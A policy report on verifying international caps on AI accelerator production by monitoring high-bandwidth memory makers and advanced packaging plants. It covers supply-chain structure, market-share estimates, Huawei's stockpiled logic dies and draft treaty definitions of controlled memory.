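# Monitoring high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging to verify limits on AI chip production

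## How an AI accelerator is put together

An AI accelerator, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend chip, is a finished chip package for training or running AI models. The package contains one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and next to them several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the data. Different factories make the logic dies and the memory. A packaging plant then joins them with very dense wiring, a step called advanced packaging.

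If a group of states agreed to cap the computing power available for AI, each party would declare its accelerators, and inspectors would have to find out whether it had made any others. Inspectors could confirm the declared chips mostly by counting them on site. Undeclared chips are harder to find because no one will show them to inspectors, so the evidence has to come from earlier in the production chain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists two ways to get it. Firms could document the transfer and storage of components along the whole chain, or inspectors could monitor the logic fabs (the factories that make logic dies) through cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of such mechanisms, proposes tracking every new chip from the fab through testing and packaging to its installation in a controlled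 facility. It also notes that only a handful of HBM producers and packaging facilities exist worldwide. This suggests that inspectors could take a shortcut by monitoring memory and packaging and largely leaving the logic fabs alone.

### What the memory does

A processor's headline speed is the number of calculations it can do per second, but it can only work on data that has arrived from memory. AI chips often sit idle waiting for data, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). William Wulf and Sally McKee called this problem the "memory wall" in 1994, when processors were getting faster much more quickly than memory was.

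Ordinary DRAM, the working memory of computers, sits in separate chips on the motherboard and reaches the processor through fairly narrow channels. HBM is also DRAM, but manufacturers stack the dies, run electrical connections vertically through them, and place the stack a few millimeters from the processor. *Advancements in HBM Process Technology* (Hsu, 2025) shows that almost all of the gain in speed comes from having more data lines. A chip of DDR5, the current standard DRAM for PCs and servers, has four data lines and moves 2.4 to 3.2 gigabytes per second. A stack of HBM4, the newest HBM in mass production, has 2,048 lines and moves 2,048 to 2,560 gigabytes per second. Each HBM4 line is only about one and a half times as fast as a DDR5 line, but the stack has 512 times as many lines as the DDR5 chip.

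Nvidia lists its current accelerator, the Rubin GPU, with 288 gigabytes of HBM4 and 19.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, gave the number of stacks as eight. Each stack therefore holds 36 gigabytes and delivers 2.4 terabytes per second, and the GPU can read its entire memory in 15 milliseconds. Matching that bandwidth with DDR5 would take at least 6,000 chips. Running a language model means reading its parameters from memory over and over, so memory bandwidth often determines how fast the model answers.

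One Rubin rack of 72 GPUs contains 576 HBM stacks. Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, said on December 1, 2026 that the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, which 박 converted into 576,000 stacks a month. At twelve DRAM dies per stack, this one Nvidia product uses close to seven million DRAM dies a month.

HBM is older than the AI boom. AMD began the work that led to it in the mid-2000s, and AI Frontiers dates the first HBM, made by AMD's partner SK Hynix, to December 2013. The first product to use it was a gaming chip released in 2015. Data-center GPUs followed a year later, and every major maker of AI chips now relies on HBM. The table's bandwidth figures for HBM2E and later versions come from Hsu. The HBM2 figure is the maximum in a revision of the industry standard that TechPowerUp reported, and the earliest HBM2 was slower.

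| Generation | Mass production from | Data lines per stack | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Nvidia generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | up to 307 | Pascal |
| HBM2E | 2020 | 1,024 | 410–461 | Ampere |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 717–819 | Hopper |
| HBM3E | 2024 | 1,024 | 1,024–1,254 | Blackwell |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 2,048–2,560 | Rubin |

Public signs of a new memory generation appear before mass production begins. JEDEC, the memory standards body, published HBM4 in April 2025, with stacks of 4, 8, 12 or 16 DRAM dies and bandwidth of up to 2 terabytes per second, though Rubin's stacks already run faster. In January 2026 TrendForce (2026), a market-research firm, still expected mass production no earlier than the end of the first quarter, while the makers reworked their samples to meet stricter requirements from Nvidia. Samsung then reported with its first-quarter results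 that it had begun selling HBM4 for Rubin.

### From wafers to a finished stack

The logic die starts as a blank 12-inch silicon wafer at TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer. TSMC makes the logic for most leading accelerators. A film in Nvidia's keynote, transcribed in *NVIDIA at COMPUTEX 2025* (2025), follows one Blackwell accelerator from the blank wafer onward. Hundreds of processing and lithography steps build up the transistors layer by layer. TSMC then cuts the wafer into dies, tests them and passes on the good ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, says the yield, or share of units that work, is typically 50 to 85 percent for the most advanced logic, and lower for larger dies.

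The memory starts on a different wafer, in a DRAM factory belonging to SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. These three companies make nearly all of the world's HBM; Chinese producers are some years behind. Through most of production, an HBM wafer looks much like any other DRAM wafer. Applied Materials' *HBM* counts about 700 process steps for conventional DRAM and only around 19 more for HBM; the company sells the machines for most of the added steps. TrendForce (2024) reports that an HBM die was 35 to 45 percent larger than a DDR5 die of the same capacity and process, with a yield 20 to 30 percent lower once the manufacturer had added the vertical connections.

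Those connections are through-silicon vias, or TSVs. Machines etch narrow holes into the silicon and fill them with copper. All three makers do this after forming the transistors and before laying the metal wiring on top. An HBM4 stack has more than 20,000 TSVs, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by SK hynix.

Next, the factory puts tiny solder bumps on the front of the wafer, bonds it to a temporary carrier so that it won't break, and grinds down the back until the vias can connect on that side too. It then adds bumps to the back. The dies must be very thin because an HBM4 stack may be no more than 775 micrometers tall, however many dies it contains. In a stack of sixteen, Hsu puts each DRAM die at 20 to 25 micrometers thick, much thinner than a human hair, with gaps of about 5 micrometers between dies.

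The factory then removes the carrier and stacks the dies on a base die, which connects the memory to the processor. Some memory makers now buy the base die from TSMC. To bond the stack, Samsung and Micron place a film between the dies and apply heat and pressure at each layer, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM Options Increase As AI Demand Soars*. SK Hynix melts the solder for all the layers in one pass, then injects a liquid between the dies that hardens to protect them. It calls this process mass reflow-molded underfill. For stacks of twenty or more dies, SK Hynix expects to move to hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper and needs no bumps.

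A finished stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is fairly easy to recognize from its internal structure. TechInsights' *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) found that each Samsung stack in an AMD accelerator had thirteen dies, twelve of DRAM and one base die. SK Hynix tests each complete stack before shipping it, because a bad one would ruin a much more expensive package later. The stack is therefore a convenient unit for inspectors to count. It is tested, self-contained and of known capacity, and its maker has strong commercial reasons to count it too.

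### Joining memory to logic

Eight HBM4 stacks together have more than 16,000 data lines, and an ordinary circuit board cannot carry wiring that dense. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional chip packaging can't either. The usual solution is TSMC's chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS) process, which places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with fine wiring etched into it. TSMC's rivals offer processes of similar density, but TSMC packages most of the leading accelerators.

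In the Nvidia film, 32 Blackwell logic dies and 128 HBM stacks go onto a single interposer wafer. A Blackwell accelerator uses two dies and eight stacks, so one wafer yields at most sixteen accelerators. The plant bakes, molds and cures the assembly, cuts it up, and mounts each piece on a substrate, the base that links the package to a circuit board. TSMC shares this work with SPIL and Amkor, packaging houses that assemble and test chips for other companies. Another firm, KYEC, does the final test, running each Blackwell for several hours in an oven at 125 degrees Celsius. Companies such as Foxconn then put the accelerators on boards and the boards into racks.

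When packaging fails, the plant throws away the logic die and the memory along with the package. Epoch AI assumes this happens to 1 to 5 percent of packages in the mature version of CoWoS, and to a higher share in the newer version that Blackwell needs. So even an honest manufacturer will use more memory stacks than its accelerators contain.

HBM has to be on hand before packaging can start, whereas computer makers used to add memory last, by plugging it into a finished motherboard. This may be the most useful fact about the assembly sequence for inspectors, because it means that the logic dies and memory stacks must at some point be in the same plant, and that a manufacturer cannot finish the accelerator first and obtain the memory later.

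### How long it takes

The table combines Epoch AI's working assumptions with the HBM production cycle from TrendForce. Epoch counts logic from the day the finished wafer leaves the fab, and memory and packaging from the day the parts enter the packaging line.

| Step | Who does it for most leading accelerators | Time before the accelerator ships |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM wafer started | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | more than two quarters |
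| Logic wafer finished | TSMC | about 10 weeks (range 8–14) |
| HBM stacks committed to packages | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply them | about 8 weeks (range 8–16) |
| CoWoS packaging started | TSMC, with SPIL and Amkor | about 8 weeks (range 6–10) |
| Final test | KYEC and others | within those 8 weeks |

An accelerator that ships at the start of December therefore went into packaging in early October, with logic dies from a wafer that TSMC finished in late September. Its DRAM dates from June at the latest, and quite possibly from the spring. These dates are based on averages, and Epoch AI notes that the timing varies considerably with the chip, the designer and the state of the market. Finished chips can also sit in a warehouse. Epoch cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 accelerators in stock at the end of 2025, some of which it had probably made early that year.

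The delays both help and hinder an inspector. A party that decides to cheat and has no hidden stock of memory must start DRAM wafers more than half a year before they yield anything usable, so somebody has a long time in which they might notice. But the stacks that leave a memory factory in a given month are not the ones inside that month's accelerators, so a simple monthly comparison of the two would show gaps even when nobody had cheated.

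### Bottlenecks and chokepoints

This report uses "bottleneck" for the input in shortest supply at a given time, and "chokepoint" for a production stage that has few suppliers and no ready substitute, even when supply is plentiful. Writing on this supply chain often uses the two terms interchangeably.

The bottleneck in accelerator production shifts over time. In Epoch AI's account, packaging held back production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded, and memory became the constraint, with customers reportedly offering to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Epoch expected the memory shortage to last through 2027 and advanced logic to tighten as well. The bottleneck is not always clear from outside. In mid-November 2026, *엔비디아 루빈 공급망 '이중 병목'설…삼성·SK HBM4에 두산 기판 소재까지* (이, 2026) reported talk that volume shipments of Rubin would slip into 2027, which some people blamed on HBM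 supply and others on substrate yields. Two weeks later Nvidia announced its thousand racks a month. The research firm Counterpoint thought that limits on memory bandwidth, packaging, networking and electric power might all persist, according to *엔비디아 '루빈' 전환에 삼성·하닉 성장 기회…중국 규제는 변수* (권, 2026).

Power is a bottleneck but not a chokepoint, since a data center may wait years for it but many companies know how to generate it. After the middle of 2025, the CoWoS shortage had eased, but CoWoS was still a chokepoint because, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, there was no alternative to TSMC at comparable scale or yield.

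A monitoring scheme needs chokepoints. If every leading accelerator has to pass through one of a few plants, inspectors can watch those plants during both gluts and shortages. Scarcity alone doesn't guarantee this, and over time it may make monitoring harder, because high prices give everyone a reason to look for a way around the scarce part.

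## Choosing which production stage to monitor

Inspectors could monitor logic dies, memory or packaging, and the choice depends on four things. If only a few firms at a few sites supply the input, a small inspectorate can cover them. If nearly all the output goes into AI accelerators, a violator can't easily pass off prohibited production as meant for other products. If designers can build an accelerator without the input, monitoring it will miss some accelerators. If firms add capacity quickly, the inspectors' list of sites will soon be out of date.

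Leading-edge logic is the most concentrated of the three inputs and the only one that every accelerator needs. But a smaller share of it goes into AI, because the same fabs also make processors for phones and PCs. That difference is the main reason to monitor memory and packaging instead.

| Test | HBM | CoWoS-class packaging | Leading-edge logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Three firms make nearly all of it | TSMC, with other firms adding close to 30% of capacity in 2026 | TSMC has about 90% of capacity |
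| Share of 2025 output that went to four US accelerator designers | About 90% | About 87% | About 10% |
| Can an accelerator do without it? | Yes, with less bandwidth | Yes, if it does without HBM or uses a rival process | No |
| Growth in supply, 2024 to 2025 | Roughly doubled (by value) | Roughly doubled | Grew by about half |
| What slows new capacity | Cleanroom space, though makers can convert ordinary DRAM lines | Less than for the other two | Cleanroom space |

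### How much of the output goes into accelerators

Epoch AI's *Methodology* has the best public estimates of where these inputs go. It covers four American designers: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. In 2025 they took about 90 percent of the world's HBM by value and 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only about 10 percent of leading-edge logic, which here means the 3nm and 5nm process families. (Smaller numbers mark newer generations.) In 2024 they took 66 percent of the HBM and 7 percent of the logic.

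Chip firms don't publish these figures, so Epoch AI reconstructs them from company accounts. It works out how many accelerators of each type a designer's revenue represents, and adds chips that the designer had made but not yet sold. It shifts the totals back by eight to ten weeks, to the time when the factories used the parts, and then converts accelerators into parts. For memory the conversion is:

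HBM spending = accelerators × gigabytes per accelerator × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Dividing by the yield allows for stacks that the plant throws away with failed packages.

Epoch AI estimates the total supply of each input with a different method. TSMC reported $8.01 billion of revenue from 3nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At an assumed $20,000 a wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers, and since TSMC has about 90 percent of world capacity, the world total is about 445,000. For HBM, Epoch AI divides one maker's HBM revenue by that maker's market share. For CoWoS, it takes analysts' estimates of capacity at the end of each year and draws a straight line between them. Many of these figures are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs the calculation 10,000 times with different values, as its *FAQ* explains.

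Outside estimates mostly agree. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's share of the HBM market in 2025 at 69 percent and TrendForce at 68 percent, though they differ more on AMD (7 and 10 percent). An older version of Epoch AI's analysis gave more than 90 percent for both memory and packaging, and 12 percent for logic. It assumed that fabs make the logic dies 16 weeks before an accelerator ships, while the newer version assumes ten, so it compared the same accelerators with an earlier and smaller supply of wafers. Even with these revisions, the figure for logic remains far below those for memory and packaging.

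The gap matters to an inspector because phone processors also use 3nm-family wafers. Apple alone probably used more of them in 2025 than all four AI designers together. An inspector in the fab would have to confirm that wafers recorded as phone processors really were phone processors, and mislabeling even a small share could hide many accelerators. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) calculates that moving 5 percent of TSMC's 2026 3nm smartphone wafers to accelerators, or about 22,000 wafers, would make about 100,000 extra Rubin GPUs. TSMC had 3nm capacity of 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter, mainly at its Fab 18 complex, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). The logic dies for 100,000 undeclared GPUs would therefore use about four days of that capacity.

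The same GPUs would need 800,000 HBM stacks. A memory maker can't pass those off as phone parts, because phones don't use HBM. Inspectors would still have to find out which accelerators the stacks went into, but they wouldn't have to sort accelerators from everything else.

Die size may help inspectors tell AI accelerators from other chips. Phone processors are small, while accelerator dies are often close to the largest size that a lithography machine can print, around 850 square millimeters. Asking to see every order for large dies would be a useful check, but designers could evade it by splitting the logic into smaller dies. Huawei's 2025 flagship had two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, and its successor has two of about 400, a change that Epoch AI attributes to poor yields on large dies.

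Logic production is also becoming a clearer indicator of AI chip production. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3nm output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027, as accelerators move to 3nm and phones move on to 2nm. These figures include the ordinary processors and network switches used alongside accelerators, so they aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 10 percent. Still, if the forecast holds, there will be few phone chips at 3nm to hide AI chips among. Someone evading the limits could use an older process, though, and Huawei's accelerators show that a 7nm-class process is still worth using. Older logic lines make many kinds of chips, while older generations of HBM still go mostly into accelerators, so monitoring memory keeps its advantage despite the changes at 3nm.

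Cost is another reason to prefer memory. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52 percent of the four designers' component spending at the start of 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025, when packaging accounted for 15 percent and logic for 13 percent. Memory's share could be as low as 54 percent if memory cost less than Epoch AI assumes and everything else cost more, or as high as 73 percent in the reverse case. Even at 54 percent, memory would be the largest component expense, so anyone making accelerators in secret would have to make large payments to whoever supplied it.

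Epoch AI's estimates, which are made from public accounts, leave a remainder called "Other" that covers designers it doesn't track, idle capacity, hidden stocks and error. For HBM, the remainder jumped to 36 percent, about $2.65 billion, in the last quarter of 2024, when Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM ahead of US export controls. It fell to 15 percent in the next quarter. The diversion was therefore big enough to show up in the estimates, but Epoch AI already had reports of the stockpiling when it interpreted the jump, and it could match only $1.3 to $1.7 billion of the remainder to Samsung's reported shipments in December. Inspectors would need the makers' own counts, because the roughly $1 billion left unmatched is enough, at $15 a gigabyte, to buy the memory for more than 200,000 of Nvidia's B300 accelerators.

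### How quickly new suppliers appear

TSMC was nearly the only supplier at 3nm in 2026. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) calls this temporary. Samsung and Intel are behind, and most designers choose a process one to three years before production, so they can't switch quickly.

HBM has three suppliers, and the newest generation, HBM4, depends heavily on SK Hynix. Nvidia certified all three suppliers for HBM4 in June 2026, according to TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*, a consultancy's research note. The note includes early estimates that SK Hynix would supply 60 to 70 percent of the memory for Rubin and Samsung 20 to 30 percent. Certification is a barrier for a fourth supplier that wants Nvidia's business, but much less of one for a government that wants accelerators for its own use, since it can accept slower memory with more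 failures.

Packaging has expanded the fastest. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's CoWoS capacity was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. In mid-2025 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, projected 88,000 for the end of 2026. By March 2026 TSMC's target was 125,000, according to Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) cites Taiwanese press estimates that had reached 120,000 to 140,000 by June, with another 50,000 to 60,000 from packaging houses. If those estimates are right, TSMC's capacity will have grown about ninefold in three years, and the DIGITIMES forecast was about a third too low only a year after publication.

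The shortage itself caused much of this, because customers who couldn't get CoWoS went to packaging houses such as SPIL and Amkor, or to rival processes such as Intel's. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) described the same spillover in July. DIGITIMES also listed SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese packaging firm, among the companies expanding. Each of these firms adds plants that an inspectorate would have to visit. TSMC alone runs ten advanced packaging facilities, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026).

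New logic and memory capacity takes longer because it needs new cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that house the machines. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two years, even while it ran its 3nm lines above their nominal capacity. Memory makers are also short of cleanroom space, but unlike logic makers, they can convert lines that now make ordinary DRAM. Doing so sacrifices a lot of ordinary DRAM, since HBM uses about three times as much wafer area per bit, and close to four times with HBM4. A determined state might accept that loss. Epoch AI cites a forecast that CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, would go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026.

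By this test, a fixed list of sites is least reliable for packaging. It is more reliable for memory, as long as inspectors also monitor ordinary DRAM factories, which adds considerably to their work.

### Why scarcity can't be relied on

Epoch AI's quarterly figures show the shortage moving from packaging to memory during 2025. The four designers used 98 percent of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then added capacity, and the designers' share fell to between 83 and 86 percent for the rest of the year. Their share of HBM was 64 to 68 percent during 2024 but reached 97 percent in the last quarter of 2025.

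When supply is this tight, customers do some of the monitoring. If an HBM stack goes into an undeclared accelerator, Nvidia or Google doesn't get a stack it ordered and will want to know why. Once there is slack, customers won't notice the diversion because they still receive their orders. In the last quarter of 2025, the four designers did not use about 16 percent of CoWoS capacity, or around 30,000 wafers, enough for up to half a million accelerators the size of Blackwell. Other designers certainly used some of that capacity, but a plant with idle lines could package undeclared accelerators without delaying any declared orders.

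In 2026 logic capacity also became scarce, as Epoch AI had expected. By March Chiam and colleagues considered it the main bottleneck, with memory next and packaging easing. TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said in July that the gap in advanced logic capacity was far larger than outsiders imagined, according to TechNews' *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景* (2026). The evidence on packaging is more mixed. A TSMC vice president, Jun He, said in August that the company was "very close" to meeting demand, and named memory and substrates as the bottlenecks. A month later Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported that CoWoS packaging was still in short supply, along with both logic processes.

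Today's conditions are a poor guide to conditions under an agreement. A binding cap on accelerators would cut demand for all three inputs at once, probably ending the shortage that makes monitoring look easy now. Memory makers and packaging plants that had spent years expanding would have idle production lines and face pressure from investors.

Concentration among suppliers is more durable, at least for memory. The same three companies dominated HBM production in 2024, when the four designers took two-thirds of the supply, and in late 2025, when they took almost all of it. TSMC also kept its position in logic over that period. But its hold on packaging has loosened, and the packaging lines that other firms built during the shortage will remain after it ends.

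### Huawei's stock of logic dies

Huawei's case is a rough natural experiment, because the company obtained plenty of logic dies and then ran short of memory. It allegedly used front companies to buy more than two million chips from TSMC, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the total above 2.9 million logic dies and calls the supply a violation of export controls. SemiAnalysis calculated that the dies were enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs, which use one each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two. TechInsights took several 910Cs apart and found logic dies made by TSMC and an older type of HBM, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

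By 2025 Huawei also had a growing supply of dies from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends that year, and that it could have made 1,175,000 with enough memory for all of its logic dies. For 2026 they forecast about 300,000 910Cs without more foreign memory, compared with more than five million if memory were not a constraint. The Chinese government also seems to have seen memory as the main constraint. In trade talks it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

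Huawei's actual output in 2026 looks higher than that forecast. Epoch AI's estimate is 1.5 million Ascends, nearly twice the 2025 figure:

| Ascend model | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 750,000 of these have HBM, slightly fewer than in 2025. So the shortage did limit production of HBM accelerators, and Huawei responded by designing one without it, the 950PR, which has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. For a monitoring scheme, this means that control over HBM can limit the output of accelerators that use it, but also gives designers a strong reason to stop using it.

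An obvious flaw in the experiment is that memory became the limit partly because Huawei had already evaded the limit on logic. Patel and colleagues think Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without TSMC's dies. The case could equally support monitoring logic fabs. On this reading, the largest known diversion of AI hardware components began at TSMC, and inspectors who watched only memory and packaging would have missed it until the dies reached a packaging plant, when most of the work was already done.

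Simple arithmetic helps to weigh the two readings. A 910C needs two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, so the number that Huawei can build is at most the smaller of two figures:

logic dies ÷ 2, or HBM stacks ÷ 8

The 2.9 million dies are enough for 1.45 million accelerators. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had obtained 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million. An inspector who knew the exact number of stacks could cap the estimate of HBM accelerators without knowing anything about the dies. But the inspector has to know about all the stacks, including those made before the agreement began. If several million are left out of the count, memory no longer gives a useful limit, and the number of logic dies is the next best thing to know.

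A stockpile of dies also shortens the warning time. A party with a stockpile needs only one undetected delivery of memory stacks and about eight weeks in a packaging plant, whereas a party without one must first make the logic and memory, which adds months. If the agreement controlled memory and packaging but not bare dies, the party with the stockpile might not have broken it before the delivery.

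This is a good argument for some oversight of logic, but it doesn't require cameras in every fab. Counting wafers would have done little to expose Huawei's orders. About 80 dies of 665 square millimeters fit on a wafer, so the 2.9 million dies came from at least 36,000 wafers, while TSMC's 3nm and 5nm lines alone produced more than two million wafers in 2024. It would have been more useful to ask who was ordering millions of very large dies, which plant would package them, and where that plant would get its HBM. TSMC could answer the first question from its own customer records. Answering the other two requires records from packaging plants and memory makers, and a declaration of any bare dies already in storage.

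## Defining and declaring the controlled memory and packaging

Before inspectors can ask for such records, the parties have to agree which memory and packaging the agreement covers, who must report on them, how often, and what happens when the numbers don't match. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the fullest draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. The draft leaves most of these questions open. It defines AI chips as specialized circuits designed mainly for AI computations, and defers the precise wording to a future annex.

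The annex would matter a great deal for memory. An HBM stack does no AI computation, so on a literal reading it isn't an AI chip. But HBM and most current DRAM do count as "advanced computer chips", which the draft defines as any chips made on a 28-nanometer process or better. Parties could therefore trade HBM stacks with each other without restriction, but would need authorization to sell ordinary laptop memory to a country outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues can't have intended to leave HBM trade between parties unrestricted, since their draft also provides for monitoring HBM production.

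### Four ways to define the memory

The simplest definition is a list of product names, from HBM2 to HBM4. It would need revising about every two years, as new generations appear, and variants would raise doubts about what it covers even sooner. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* compares HBM4 with a sibling product that the list might or might not include. Referring to the JEDEC standard doesn't remove the doubt, because products depart from it. Micron, for example, advertises HBM4 at more than 2.8 terabytes per second, against the standard's 2. A list of names can also cover too much, since HBM has been used in gaming chips as well as accelerators.

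US export controls use a physical measure instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), issued that December, defines it as:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack or package in square millimeters

The rule covers DRAM with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, whether or not it follows the JEDEC standard. All HBM then in production exceeded that figure. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* gives the threshold as 3.3, but in the rule that is the limit below which sellers may ship covered memory to China without a license if they meet a set of conditions. At 3.3 and above they need a license, which Washington presumes it will deny to Chinese companies. CSIS expected this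 to allow HBM2 under conditions and block everything newer. Some HBM2 may also reach the limit, because a 90-square-millimeter stack has a density of 3.3 at 297 gigabytes per second, and the fastest HBM2 runs at 307.

The measure separates HBM from ordinary DRAM by a wide margin. A DDR5 chip, at 3.2 gigabytes per second, would have to be smaller than 1.6 square millimeters to exceed a density of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. One of Rubin's HBM stacks would have to be larger than 1,200 square millimeters to fall below that density, and even the largest logic dies are about 850 square millimeters.

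The rule's weak point is that it uses the area of the package when a stack sits inside one. A maker could therefore bring that 307-gigabyte-per-second HBM2 stack under the threshold by putting it in a package of 154 square millimeters. Measuring the silicon instead would prevent this, but it would also raise the figure for fast graphics memory, so negotiators would have to recalculate the threshold. Designers could also deliberately keep memory just below the threshold. An accelerator with 800 square millimeters of such memory would have nearly 1.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, a twelfth of Rubin's.

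The US rule leaves out memory that shares a package with a processor, because other provisions cover the processor. An agreement shouldn't copy this exclusion, because someone could mount HBM on a cheap processor, ship the package as an uncontrolled chip and then remove the memory.

A third definition describes the memory by its structure, as two or more DRAM dies with vertical connections between them. Inspectors can check this by cutting open a sample, without running it. The definition can also cover unstacked dies that have TSVs, which have no usable bandwidth to measure. However, it is too broad, because some high-capacity server modules also contain DRAM stacked with TSVs. Small details of wording can also create loopholes. If the definition requires a base die, a designer could avoid it by bonding the DRAM directly to the processor. If it requires solder bumps, it will miss stacks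 made with hybrid bonding.

The last option is to control memory according to what the finished package can do. The US rule measures a processor's total processing performance:

total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

An Nvidia H100, the main accelerator of 2023, scores 15,840. Some consumer chips score more than 4,800, and the rule has special provisions at that level for chips not meant for data centers. This measure suits finished accelerators but comes too late for memory, because a stack in a warehouse isn't yet part of any package. Designers could also divide one large accelerator into several packages that each score below the limit.

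Two tiers would probably work best. Memory with a density above 2 would need full tracking. For other DRAM with TSVs, stacked or not, makers would only have to report quantities and buyers. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly sorts chemicals into schedules with different obligations. The definition would also need to be quick to change. In the MIRI draft, a technical body proposes new definitions, which the United States or China can veto. Its director can make urgent changes that take effect immediately and last thirty days, but only to limits on training, the size of chip clusters and the scope of restricted research. It would make sense to add the memory definition to that list.

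Packaging is easier to define by what the step does than by the process it uses. A definition that names "CoWoS" would miss Intel's process, because CoWoS is TSMC's name for its own. One based on a minimum wiring density would cover packages without any HBM, and would miss HBM on a coarser substrate if designers make that work. A better definition would cover any step that attaches controlled memory to a logic die or removes it, whatever the method or plant.

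### What published proposals require

No published proposal would have inspectors monitor memory and packaging without also monitoring logic fabs. Article VI of the MIRI draft starts with fabrication and lists HBM, logic, testing, packaging and assembly. The commentary suggests monitoring these together, along with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A plant must stop making AI chips if inspectors can't track its production. Sales within the agreement have a presumption of approval, and sales outside it have a presumption of denial. The draft's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, may also cap annual production to keep any party from building up capacity it could use after withdrawing.

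Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* backs up its chip tracking with the same two rules: a presumption against transfers outside the regime and a halt for fabs that inspectors can't track. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking is feasible because HBM and packaging have few suppliers, but they would still monitor the fabs. They think nobody could build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today, but expect this to change if dangerous AI comes to need much less computing power. Monitoring memory would then be a useful second check, since a hidden logic fab would still need a supply of HBM.

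Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* leaves the most room for tracking to start somewhere other than fabrication. It would track chips from fabrication "if this remains a tight bottleneck", and would base its register of production sites on whatever the bottlenecks are at the time. By that reasoning, inspectors could start with memory if memory were the tighter constraint. The proposal still includes fab inspections. It also calls for a registry of each chip's owner and location, for which it cites earlier work including Baker's 2023 study of nuclear arms control. Memory and packaging records would add an independent estimate of how many finished chips that registry should contain.

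*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) concentrates on fabs and their supplies. Inspectors would check that a fab makes no more than a set number of chips, or only authorized designs, and could confirm a shutdown from satellite images and electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, including the MIRI draft and Scher and Thiergart's. Six would track chip production, three would inspect fabs and two would cap output, but the comparison has no separate category for memory or packaging. An agreement that relied only on memory and packaging would therefore go against nearly all the proposals, and its supporters would have to argue that easier access makes up for the weaker coverage.

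### Who declares, and how often

Under most arms control treaties the state is responsible for the declaration, but here companies would have to do the counting. The United States set a precedent in 1998 with a law, backed by Commerce Department regulations, requiring its companies to comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Whoever physically holds the memory should declare it, regardless of who owns it. Otherwise a stack that Nvidia has bought and TSMC is storing might be counted twice or not at all.

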